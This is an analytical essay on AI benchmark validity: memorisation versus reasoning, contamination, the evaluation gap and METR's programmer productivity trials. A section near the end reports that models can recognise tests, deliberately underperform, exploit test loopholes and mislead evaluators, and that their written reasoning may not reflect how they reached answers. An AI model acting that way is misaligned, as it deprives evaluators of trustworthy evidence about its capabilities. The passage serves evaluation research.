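Longer tasks would solve part of the problem, but timing people on them takes a lot of skilled work. A set of 20 tasks that each take a person 40 hours, with five people timed on each, would need 4,000 hours, or about two years for one full-time programmer. If the horizon was 40 hours when the work began and kept doubling every four months, it would reach 80 hours four months later. METR could share the work among many programmers, but someone would still have to design the tasks and check that their scoring was fair, which OpenAI's audit showed to be difficult even for much shorter tasks.

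## Whether high scores show reasoning or memorisation

In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and found that leading models had been trained on some of its problems. Critics of AI suspect that much of the progress on benchmarks comes from models repeating material from their training data.

Bengio shared some of that suspicion in the interim report of May 2024. He wrote that leading models had unexpected weaknesses on some benchmarks, "indicating that they partly or fully rely on memorising patterns". A few pages earlier, he wrote that it was "contested" how far these systems show genuine reasoning or common sense, and warned that researchers often use both terms without defining them well. The two passages are hard to reconcile, because if test results already indicate that models rely on memorising, at least part of the question is settled.

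### Three claims under one name

Someone who says that a model "just memorises" may mean that the test questions or answers were in its training data. They may instead mean that the model applies patterns from similar questions and goes wrong when a familiar question changes. Or they may mean that it lacks some abstract ability, such as reasoning about causes, no matter how well it scores. Different evidence bears on each claim:

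| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The answers were in the training data | The model can recite the old questions, or does worse on new ones of equal difficulty | It does just as well on questions written after its training |
| The model matches familiar patterns | Its score falls when someone changes a detail that shouldn't matter | Its score stays the same |
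| The model lacks an abstract ability | It keeps failing at one kind of task, however researchers present it | It succeeds at a task that critics said in advance would require the ability |

Whether a model has memorised test answers and whether it can reason are separate questions. A student may be good at mathematics despite having seen last year's exam, or may have learned the methods by rote without ever seeing it. In the January 2025 report, Bengio makes the similar point that signs of memorisation don't imply that a model cannot reason, because it may do both.

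The claim that models lack the ability to reason is the hardest to test, because whenever a model succeeds, a critic can reply that it must have found a shortcut. The claim becomes testable only when critics name a task that they think no shortcut could solve.

### How the wording changed between editions

| Publication | Wording | How Bengio presents it |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Models "partly or fully rely on memorising patterns" | As what the test results indicate |
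| January 2025 report | The same words, after "Some researchers hypothesise" | As a hypothesis |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | Success "may rely on sophisticated pattern-matching" | As what one study suggests |
| February 2026 report | Capabilities are "jagged" | As a description of uneven results |

The January 2025 report softened the claim most, turning a conclusion about models into a hypothesis that some researchers hold. In the May 2024 interim report, Bengio had also reported a "general consensus" that AI fell short of human-level reasoning, which the capability chapters of the January report don't repeat. The interim report said AI "arguably" lacked deep conceptual understanding, while the January report attributes that view to "some scientists" and adds a paragraph of evidence on the other side. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, between the two reports, which probably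 explains some of the added caution.

The January report is more critical in one place, where Bengio quotes the view that these systems "cannot perform genuine logical reasoning" but adds that expert opinion on this is mixed.

The January report also makes a smaller change to the description of contamination. The interim report said that developers had in some cases "accidentally" trained models on benchmark solutions. The January report omits "accidentally", which leaves open whether some developers did so on purpose, but it offers no evidence that any did.

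By October 2025 the dispute had shifted from memorisation to pattern-matching. Bengio describes a debate over whether recent gains reflect "genuine reasoning ability" or pattern-matching. Even the second view credits models with considerably more ability than memorisation does, because a system that is good at matching patterns can solve many problems it has never seen, rather than only repeat answers.

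The key points on current capabilities in the February 2026 report describe the failures without explaining them. Bengio and colleagues list problems that need "novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning" among the things most experts agree AI cannot do. "Compositional" reasoning means combining many smaller steps, each of which may depend on earlier ones. This claim is easier to check than one about genuine reasoning, because someone can give a model such a problem and see whether it solves it. But calling capabilities "jagged" doesn't help an official predict the next failure. An explanation would, because a model that relies on leaked answers will fail on new questions, and one that relies on familiar patterns will fail on questions that don't fit them.

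The sceptical passages also rest on fewer sources than they appear to. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report uses one source, marked with an asterisk as company work, to help support five statements. Four concern irrelevant sentences, problems with many steps, unfamiliar situations and rare versions of tasks, and the fifth is the quotation about logical reasoning. A reader could easily think that five research teams had reached these findings separately.

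### Answers in the training data

Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, and people post benchmark questions and solutions online. The interim report notes that this makes it difficult to tell a model's new abilities from memorised answers.

Some arithmetic shows how much contamination can explain. Suppose a model has memorised a share *m* of the answers on a test and can solve a share *r* of the other questions. Its score is then

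*s* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*r*

If the model scores 80% and has memorised 20% of the answers, its real ability, *r*, is 0.75. That is five points lower than its score, which is enough to change its rank among similar models. To score 80% with a real ability of only 40%, it would need to have memorised two-thirds of the answers. Modest contamination can therefore explain a narrow lead, but only very heavy contamination can explain a rise of 40 points.

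The most direct check is to write new questions as hard as the old ones and compare the scores. A model that gets 80% on 1,000 old questions and 75% on 1,000 new ones has a gap of about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck. With 100 questions in each set, the same gap would be less than one standard error and could easily be luck.

The new questions may also happen to be slightly harder, which would produce the same gap in scores as contamination. One way to check is to give both sets to a model trained before the old questions were published. If that model also does worse on the new set, the new questions are probably harder.

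The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 says that results on AI capabilities often fail to replicate when researchers repeat a test on different data. Possible causes include contamination and an original test that was too small. The report recommends large and diverse sets of questions that grow over time, which would help with both problems.

#### Two results from programming

The First Key Update reports a more direct sign of memorisation. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) measured how much of models' output matched the text of benchmark problems word for word. The overlap was as high as 35% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18% on similar tasks from other programming benchmarks.

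Bengio takes this to indicate that models had memorised benchmark questions during training. That is reasonable, and OpenAI's audit later supported it. But the relevant figure is the difference of 17 percentage points, not the full 35%, because programmers often write the same things in the same way, so some overlap would occur without memorising. The overlap also can't be used to calculate how many points memorising added to a model's score, because a model may remember the description of a fault and still have to work out the repair.

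The result from *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) is harder to interpret. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues designed the benchmark to minimise contamination. Without external tools, the best reasoning model solved 53% of the medium-difficulty problems and none of the hard ones. Bengio introduces this result with "Similarly", straight after the overlap on SWE-bench, as if the low scores were another sign of contamination.

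These scores alone don't show contamination, since a score of zero on hard problems may only mean that the problems are hard. To show contamination, someone would have to compare the scores with results on older problems of equal difficulty. The 53% score is better evidence of reasoning than of memorisation, because a system that could only repeat leaked answers should have solved almost nothing on a test built to avoid leaks.

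### Familiar questions with a twist

Contamination concerns questions the model has seen. Another group of experiments takes a familiar kind of question and changes something that shouldn't affect the difficulty. Here is an invented example:

> A library lends 40 books on Monday and 35 on Tuesday. Six of Tuesday's books have blue covers. How many books does it lend in total?

The answer is 75, and the colour of the covers is irrelevant. But in most school problems every number has a purpose, and phrases like "six of them" often come before a subtraction. A solver that relies on these patterns may subtract six and answer 69.

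In the January 2025 report, Bengio cites two studies in which models became much less accurate after researchers inserted obviously irrelevant sentences into primary school problems. The accuracy of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell by 17.5%. The report doesn't give the model's original score. If it was 95%, the model would still have answered about 78% of the altered problems correctly, but its error rate would have risen from 5% to about 22%.

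This result suits neither the view that the model fully understood the problems nor the view that it only followed surface cues, because the extra sentences misled it, but far less often than they should have misled a model relying on surface cues alone. The result does show that a score on ordinary school problems overstates how dependable the model is on real questions, which usually contain irrelevant details.

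People can also be misled by irrelevant details, especially in an exam where they expect every number to matter. Bengio says the models' errors differ from human errors, but he gives no human score on the altered problems. If schoolchildren scored ten points lower on them, the models' drop would seem less unusual.

The First Key Update gives a much larger figure. Bengio writes that the performance of reasoning models can drop by as much as 65% when benchmark questions are rephrased, and he cites *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues. The 65% is a worst case, and reasoning models had only just begun to appear in 2024. The 17.5% drop for o1-preview suggests that reasoning models typically lost much less. An official could easily read Bengio's sentence as saying that the leading models of October 2025 lost two-thirds of their accuracy when questions were reworded.

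Two studies cited in the January report also found that language models make more mistakes in counting and arithmetic when the numbers are rare in their training data. This is hard to explain if a model has learned a general method, because the rules of addition are the same for all numbers. We would expect it if the model relies partly on examples it has seen.

The interim report describes a case in which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Researchers asked models to complete a well-known phrase with a new ending, and the larger ones were more likely to give the usual ending instead. For example, a model might be told to finish "A stitch in time saves" with "eleven" but write "nine" instead. The larger model has memorised the phrase more strongly, which interferes with following the instruction. Bengio adds that some such trends may reverse in much larger models.

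### Facts learned in one direction

The question about Germany's ninth Chancellor differs because the model had definitely seen the answer. Its training suggests why it could still fail. During initial training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word from the words before it. A sentence that begins with "Olaf Scholz" gives it practice in going from the name to the office. To practise going from the office to the name, it would need a sentence that mentions the office first. A person who remembers either sentence can usually answer both questions.

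Here the model fails to use something it has memorised, so a score on questions in the original order would overstate the model's knowledge. This probably matters more for an obscure official or a rare disease that only a few pages mention than for famous people, because the internet contains sentences about famous people in both orders.

Bengio wrote in the May 2024 report that the model "will not automatically" be able to answer, and changed this to "will not always" in the January 2025 report. The later wording is safer because it allows for a model trained on the fact in the other order.

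### Problems with many steps

Even a system that reasons well sometimes makes mistakes, and the more steps a problem has, the more likely it is to make one. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it solves 96% of two-step problems, 92% of four-step problems and 85% of eight-step problems. A lower score on long problems is therefore no evidence that the model can't reason.

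The January 2025 report cites two studies with a stronger result. As problems required more steps, error rates rose faster than a constant error rate per step would predict, so something about longer problems makes each step harder for the model. In the example above, the model might solve only 70% of eight-step problems instead of 85%, which would mean its error rate per step had risen from 2% to about 4.4%.

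Bengio concludes that these systems could not be relied on for complex problems. It is harder to conclude that they cannot reason logically, because longer problems may also have larger numbers, more text to keep track of or harder individual steps. People also lose track in long calculations.

Most general-purpose AI uses a design called the Transformer. In the interim report, Bengio writes that this design has, in theory, fundamental limits on combining arbitrary steps of reasoning, but that it was unclear how much these limits mattered in practice.

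Addition shows why they may matter less than they first appear to. Someone adding 4,786 and 3,659 in their head has to carry a digit three times before giving the first digit of the answer. On paper, they can work from the right: 6 + 9 is 15, so they write 5 and carry 1; then 8 + 5 + 1 is 14, and so on until they reach 8,445. They don't have to remember the digits they have written down. Similarly, a language model that writes out intermediate steps can use them to produce the next ones. Bengio mentions that language models above a certain size could add large numbers accurately when users prompted them to work step by step.

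Reasoning models routinely write pages of working before they answer, so a limit on what a Transformer can calculate before it writes anything is weak evidence about what these models can do.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested whether those pages of working solve the problem. They found that reasoning models could not solve problems above certain levels of complexity, even with what the researchers considered enough inference-time compute. Bengio features this study most prominently in the First Key Update's account of the debate. He writes that it suggests the models may succeed by matching patterns, and that the 65% drop in *GSM-Symbolic* "reinforced" this interpretation.

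Four of the six people who wrote *The Illusion of Thinking* also wrote *GSM-Symbolic*. This doesn't make either result wrong, but the papers' agreement is weaker support than agreement between separate teams would be. The update lists the names in its references but doesn't mention the overlap in its text.

There is also a question about what a sudden collapse shows. The Tower of Hanoi, a common puzzle for studying planning, is a good illustration. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The method is the same for any number of discs, but the shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The table assumes that a model knows the method perfectly, makes a slip once in every 1,000 moves and needs ten tokens to write each move:

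| Discs | Moves | Chance of a flawless solution | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 310 |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 1,270 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 2% | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0% | 327,670 |

This imaginary model would appear to collapse between seven and twelve discs, although its method for solving the puzzle never changes. If it could write at most 64,000 tokens, it would also be certain to run out of room and fail at 13 discs. A researcher could separate these causes by asking the model for a short program that prints the moves. A correct program would show that the model can produce the method, even if it can't write out 32,767 moves without a mistake.

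Researchers must also check that each puzzle has a solution. In one river-crossing puzzle, equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals must cross in a small boat, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle can be solved with five of each but not with six. If a test included the six-pair version and counted every unsolved puzzle as a failure, a model that correctly answered that the puzzle was impossible would be marked wrong.

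Bengio's account of *The Illusion of Thinking* mentions that the models had adequate computing resources, but not whether they had enough room to write their answers or whether small slips caused the failures. Readers need this information to decide whether the result shows a limit on the models' reasoning or on their ability to do very long calculations without a mistake.

That second limit can matter. An accountant who makes one error in 1,000 entries may understand bookkeeping perfectly, but the annual accounts will still be wrong. The limit is also much easier to fix than the first, because a program can do the repetitive part or, as in the systems for formal proofs, check each step.

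### Whether the written steps are evidence

A reasoning model's written steps appear to show directly how it reached its answer. In the February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues compare two systems on a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. The system without reasoning answers "a sugar cube" and then bends each clue to fit. The reasoning system considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rejects the pencil and the candle because the clues aren't central to how people use them, and chooses the coffee bean.

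The second answer is better, and the example shows what a chain of reasoning adds. But it can't show whether the model worked out the answer or had memorised it. If the riddle was already on the internet, the model may have reproduced a memorised answer and written the steps to fit.

Bengio cites research in which a model's stated steps did not always reflect how it had reached its answer. The First Key Update also reports that some models reached correct answers through flawed logic, while others settled on a wrong answer early and kept to it. A benchmark that checks only the final answer would give full marks to a correct answer reached through flawed logic.

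A better test of the written steps is to replace a correct intermediate result with a wrong one. If the model depends on its written steps, its final answer should change. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not use those steps to reach it.

### What fresh competition problems can rule out

New competition problems are the best defence against leaked answers because organisers keep them secret until the day of the competition. A model whose training ended earlier can't have seen the solutions. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, chaired by Bengio, cited medal-level results at the international olympiads in mathematics and computer science as evidence that AI does more than memorise. Gold-medal scores in July 2025 strengthened this argument.

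If a model is tested a month after the competition, it may find the solutions online if it can search the internet, or it may have already seen them if the developer has trained it further since the competition. A claim that the problems were new to the model should therefore state when its training ended and whether it had internet access during the test.

Testing a model on new problems doesn't rule out pattern-matching, because a new problem may need only a new combination of known techniques. Students prepare for olympiads by working through hundreds of old problems and learning which techniques suit which kinds of question, and a model can do the same on a much larger scale. It is hard to deny that solving problems this way is reasoning, as some critics would, without also denying that most medallists reason.

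The olympiad also has only six problems. Solving five of them gives a 95% range of roughly 36% to nearly 100% for the share of similar problems a model could solve. One olympiad can show that a model can solve some very hard new problems, but not how often.

Bengio points out that mathematics benchmarks concentrate on problems with clear answers and established methods, whereas working mathematicians often have incomplete information and must choose between several valid approaches. A gold medal is strong evidence that a model has done more than memorise answers. But because competition problems also have clear answers and established methods, it is much weaker evidence that the model could help decide which questions are worth asking.

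### The case on each side

Sceptics think that critics and developers alike pay too much attention to scores. In the interim report, Bengio summarises their view that current systems "fundamentally lack crucial components of intelligence". These include causal reasoning, the ability to form abstract ideas from a few examples, common sense and a flexible model of the world. A person who understands addition can add unusual numbers, and a person who understands a word problem ignores irrelevant details such as the colour of a book. When a system fails at such things, sceptics conclude that it produced its correct answers by some means other than understanding.

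The argument about causes is probably their best. A falling barometer is a good predictor of storms, but pushing its needle down by hand won't cause one. A system can learn to predict storms from barometers without learning that barometers don't cause them, and most tests would not reveal this. The interim report makes the more general point that a model that appears to reason correctly may not have identified the causes involved.

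Researchers on the other side reply that if models were generally unable to reason, they would fail on new problems, but some have succeeded. Bengio cites evidence that some models have generalised to situations they were not trained on, and that some have solved mathematics and reasoning problems whose solutions were absent from their training data. These researchers see the remaining failures as signs that models' reasoning is unreliable but improving. Early language models such as GPT-1 could rarely write a coherent paragraph, and larger models learned to do so without a new theory of language. Whether more scaling will also remove the present weaknesses is a separate dispute.

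They can also point out that the sceptics apply a standard most people would fail. People make more mistakes with awkward numbers, misread exam questions and give bad reasons for correct answers, yet few would conclude from this that people can't reason. The sceptics' best answer is that people make these mistakes when they are tired or careless, whereas a model may fail on an easy question minutes after solving a very hard one.

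For a government, the claim about robustness is the most useful part of the sceptical case because it leads to predictions. If small changes to a question cause large drops in performance, officials should test a system on their own documents before they buy it, whatever its benchmark scores. The claim about a missing ability is less useful to them unless its supporters say which tasks systems will remain unable to do.

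### Which predicted failures remain

Models can now do some of those tasks. Abstract puzzles with unfamiliar rules were the clearest test that critics had proposed, and by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol could solve the great majority of those in ARC-AGI-2. This refutes the prediction that language models would be unable to work out such rules at all, but it doesn't prove a general ability to reason abstractly, because developers can train models on published puzzles of the same type.

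The February 2026 list's entry for "heavy compositional reasoning" also looks outdated, at least for mathematics problems with a definite answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, which would be difficult without combining many dependent steps. The benchmark checks only final answers, so a few solutions may contain flawed logic, but flawed logic rarely produces so many right answers to hard problems.

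There is less evidence that AI systems have overcome other weaknesses. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks. The First Key Update cites *Has GPT-5 Achieved Spatial Intelligence?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which found that even leading models did much worse than people at recognising different views of the same object. High scores in mathematics don't show that models have since improved at this.

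AI agents still had trouble recovering from errors in the summer, when the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed to act on accurate criticism of their papers. This is a failure of reasoning in an ordinary sense, and it has little to do with memorisation.

Whether current models still fail on altered questions is harder to infer from newer benchmarks. A model that solves FrontierMath problems would probably ignore the blue covers in the library example, but because performance is "jagged", success on hard problems doesn't guarantee success on easy ones. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the experiments on current models with new variations, because the questions from 2024 have been public long enough to be in the training data.

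## Benchmark gains against reliability in real use

A model that reasons well may still be of little use in an office, where instructions are incomplete and there is no answer key. The International AI Safety Report has raised this problem since its interim edition, and by February 2026 was calling it the "evaluation gap". The evidence comes from simulated workplaces and studies of programmers doing their ordinary jobs.

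### Two kinds of validity

Bengio's interim report describes benchmarks as proxies for the performance people want, and it distinguishes two ways a proxy can fail. It can lack **internal validity**, meaning that the measurement is unsound, for example because repeated runs give different results, the benchmark has too few questions, or its official answers are wrong. It can also lack **external validity**, meaning that performance on the benchmark doesn't carry over well to real settings.

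Suppose a hospital wants AI to find the drug doses in doctors' letters. A developer tests its system on 2,000 typed letters, and the system gets about 95% right on every run. The standard error is roughly half a percentage point, so internal validity is high. But the hospital's own letters are scans with handwritten corrections, and the system gets only 70% of those right. Adding another 18,000 typed letters to the test would reduce the standard error to about 0.15 points, but the score would still be 25 points too high for this hospital.

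A larger test of the same kind therefore can't fix low external validity. The developer would have to test on letters like the hospital's. Contamination is also partly a problem of external validity, since no model has seen the answers for next week's letters.

The interim report adds that benchmarks often lack a stated scope, and that research settings always differ somewhat from real ones, which keep changing. External validity is therefore a matter of degree and can decline. For example, a test that suited the hospital last year may no longer suit it once its forms change.

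### From uneven results to the evaluation gap

In the First Key Update, Bengio describes AI systems as "excelling on some tasks while failing completely on others". The February 2026 edition uses the word "jagged", which also implies that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to whether AI can do it.

An average score hides this unevenness. Suppose two systems each complete 70% of an office's tasks. The first has a 70% chance of completing any given task. The second always completes seven kinds of task out of ten and never completes the other three. If each system gets three independent attempts at a task and someone can recognise a correct result, the first system's success rate rises to about 97%, while the second's stays at 70%. But the office can learn which seven kinds of task the second system handles and stop checking them, whereas it has to check everything the first one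 does.

Real systems have both problems. Besides jaggedness, Bengio and colleagues report that systems can give inconsistent outputs even when the input is identical.

The International AI Safety Report's executive summary defines the evaluation gap as the failure of pre-release tests to reliably predict "real-world utility or risk". The term is close in meaning to the interim report's "low external validity" but easier for officials to remember. In an example Bengio and colleagues give from medicine, AI systems have suggested diagnoses more accurately than physicians in some simulated settings, yet lack the consistency that hospitals need. They also cite a study in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people performed with its help. A doctor may reject the model's correct suggestions and accept its mistakes, and a test of the model alone can't measure that.

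### Tests that imitate a workplace

One way to narrow the gap is to make the test more like a job. The First Key Update reports three such tests of AI agents:

| Test | Result of the best agents |
|---|---|
| Simulated customer service | Fewer than 40% of tasks completed |
| Simulated small software firm, with 175 tasks such as gathering information and sending email | 30% completed |
| Open-ended web tasks, such as planning a trip or buying something | 12% completed |

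These results are much lower than the same year's scores on mathematics and science. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% range for the software firm result is about 23% to 37%. Specialists in the field judged the customer service test's simulations realistic in 90% of cases, which is some evidence of external validity. The writers' opinion piece in Transformer mentions only the customer service result, the highest of the three.

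The update gives no human scores for these tests, so readers can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to the agents and how much to unclear or very hard tasks. Bengio attributes the results partly to the agents' inability to build up knowledge of an organisation as a colleague would. That is a plausible explanation for failures in a real office, but it explains less in a simulation, where a human newcomer would also start without that knowledge. The update also cites evidence that current agents do better when developers train them to complement human workers than when they work alone, which suggests tests of unaided agents understate what a mixed team can do.

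The same passage also cites a study in which organisations had successfully put only 5% of task-specific generative AI systems into regular use, compared with 40% of general-purpose language models. These rates are weaker evidence of capability than they seem, because a company may abandon a capable system over its price, its legal risks or a change of manager.

All these results come from agents of 2025 or earlier. Scores on other tests have risen so quickly since then that 12% and 30% are not reliable descriptions of agents in late 2026. The capability chapter of the February 2026 edition mentions newer benchmarks of economically valuable tasks and remote work but gives no scores from them.

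### Small errors over many steps

Bengio and colleagues mention that a pop-up advertisement on a website can derail an agent's entire task. Small errors also accumulate over a long task, as they do in reasoning problems with many steps. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

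| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

An agent that scores 99.9% on a benchmark of single steps would succeed at a 100-step job more than twice as often as one that scores 99%, though the two scores would look almost the same. A small gain near the top of a benchmark can therefore make a large practical difference, and an almost perfect score may still be far too low for long jobs.

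If an agent notices and repairs a share *c* of its errors before they do damage, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). An agent with 99% success per step that repairs half its errors completes about 61% of 100-step tasks. If it repairs 90% of its errors, it completes about 90% of the tasks, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none.

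But checking can also introduce errors. Suppose the same agent repairs nine out of ten errors but also spoils 1% of its correct steps by wrongly "correcting" them. It then makes lasting errors on about 1.1% of steps and completes only 33% of 100-step tasks, slightly fewer than with no checking. Some errors can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong customer. Agents can also notice a fault and fail to correct it, as Kirgis and colleagues found with their research agents.

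In practice, errors are rarely independent. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. If its errors occurred independently and at a constant rate, it would complete about 94% of 27-minute tasks and 10% of 16-hour tasks. METR's fitted curve gives 80% and 33%, so the model did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than this formula predicts. Jagged performance would produce this pattern, because some short tasks contain an obstacle the model can't get past and some long tasks don't. The 37% figure therefore illustrates why small errors matter, but it is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

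### A trial with sixteen programmers

Simulations can only approximate a job, but METR ran a trial on real work, and it is the most striking evidence on the subject in either the First Key Update or the 2026 edition. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the programmers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

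The programmers listed real jobs they wanted to do, such as fixing reported bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each job was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average.

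It was important that the programmers defined the jobs before the coin flip. Many studies count completed tasks or lines of code, but a programmer with AI may divide the same work into more tasks or produce longer code that does nothing extra. Becker and colleagues instead measured the change in working time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

A negative value means that AI saved time. Here is the result beside what people had expected:

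| Source of the figure | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. A programmer who thought AI had cut the time by 20% must have believed the job would have taken about 149 minutes without it. The programmers predicted fairly well which jobs would take longest, but they misjudged the effect of AI even after many hours of using it. Surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence.

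Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think three things contributed to the slowdown: the programmers' familiarity with their projects, the projects' size, and the AI's lack of information about unwritten conventions. Most benchmarks lack these conditions because they use self-contained tasks that a program scores.

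The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase in time runs from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues caution that AI may still save a lot of time on small new projects or on code the programmer doesn't know.

In the First Key Update, Bengio similarly notes that the programmers knew their code well. He also cites larger workplace experiments in which programmers with AI completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced benefited most. The 2026 edition reports the slowdown "on complex coding tasks" but doesn't mention the programmers' familiarity with the code. An official could wrongly conclude from this that AI slows programmers down whenever the work is hard.

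### The follow-up and its missing tasks

Three weeks after the 2026 edition came out, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment, begun in August 2025. It covered 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced working time by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more).

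Both intervals include zero, so the experiment doesn't prove that AI saved time. Still, the returning programmers' result is very different from the original 19% slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the estimate for the original group as "essentially unchanged", but METR's figures contradict this.

METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back certain tasks because they didn't want to be randomly assigned to do them without AI. Pay was also lower this time, at $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

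Such missing tasks can have a large effect. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time on five of them but doesn't change the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the programmer holds back three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven take seven hours without AI and six with it, so the measured saving falls to 14%.

METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR is therefore changing the design, and the options it is considering include shorter, more intensive experiments. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. METR considers surveys flawed because people struggle to answer complex questions about quantities,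 but surveys are cheap and can cover work that an experiment can't.

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, so an official who quoted it in autumn 2026 would be describing tools more than a year old. The finding that the programmers misjudged their own speed has held up better, since nothing in the follow-up contradicts it.

### More code than finished software

Even if AI speeds up each programmer, an organisation may not produce much more. Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work needed for a release, and AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast. Planning, reviewing and testing still take as long as before, so the time for each release falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was. The team can therefore produce only about 30% more releases.

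Reviewing code may even take longer with AI. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that analyses the work of software teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. AI use wasn't randomly assigned, so the data can't show that AI caused all of the increase. The increase does fit earlier findings in the First Key Update, which cites one study in which AI-written code ran at least three times slower than human code, and another in which it was often harder to maintain.

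Programming benchmarks leave out review and maintenance, so a government that expects a high score to lead directly to cheaper software will probably be disappointed.

### When a model can recognise a test

Test results are useful only if a system behaves much the same during a test as it does afterwards. Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to 1,000 test questions. If these are typical of the questions users will ask, the true rate of harmful answers is very probably below 0.3%. But if the model can tell when it is being tested and answers differently, the 1,000 results are very weak evidence of how it behaves with users, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't help.

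The same problem affects tests for dangerous capabilities. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model can perform some dangerous task, and their test detects the ability 90% of the time when it exists and never gives a false alarm. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 2%. But if a model with the ability would deliberately fail half the tests that would otherwise have revealed it, the chance drops only to about 12%.

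In October 2025 Bengio said that some models had recognised they were being tested, and some had produced outputs that misled evaluators, for example by underperforming. He described the evidence as a small number of studies, mostly under specific laboratory conditions, and cited research that found these abilities were not yet sophisticated enough to cause harm in real use.

Four months later, Bengio and colleagues listed the problem among the key developments of the year. They wrote that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, and concluded that dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment". They didn't repeat the caution about laboratory conditions. Their conclusion is still reasonable, because it concerns what could happen, and a safety test loses much of its value once evaluators can't rule out that it missed a dangerous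 capability.

A model that underperforms on a test can look less capable than it is, while one that exploits a loophole can get credit for a task it didn't do. Evaluators can look for both behaviours in a reasoning model's written steps, but those steps don't always reflect how the model reached its answer. The First Key Update mentions attempts to examine models' internal workings instead, which would depend less on what the models write.

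### Whether the editions weigh both errors evenly

Bengio writes in the interim report's passage on external validity that researchers can also underestimate a model because they prompt it poorly or fail to combine it with other systems. He cites evidence that improvements made after the initial training can raise performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and in some cases more than a twentyfold increase would. Users often discover abilities that the developers missed.

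The interim report treats the two errors evenly, saying that tests "overestimate or underestimate" capabilities. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues mostly warned that tests overestimate AI when discussing its usefulness, but warned that tests may miss something when discussing its dangers. They also pointed out how hard it is to prove that a system cannot do a dangerous task.

This difference makes sense because a success rate that is too low to be useful could still be high enough to be dangerous. An agent that succeeds at a task on 5% of attempts would be useless to an office, but a criminal who can make 50 independent attempts, with no penalty for failing, has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

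However, tests can overstate or understate both danger and usefulness. The First Key Update acknowledges that laboratory tests of help with biological weapons may not capture the full complexity of making one, so they can overstate the danger. The 2026 edition pays less attention to the possibility that tests understate usefulness. It mentions that results depend on the user's skill but develops the point very little. Becker and colleagues took this possibility more seriously in their trial. They noted that the programmers had used relatively little of the models' capacity to generate text, and that better prompting or scaffolding might have produced a speedup, although they had no clear evidence that weak elicitation caused the slowdown.

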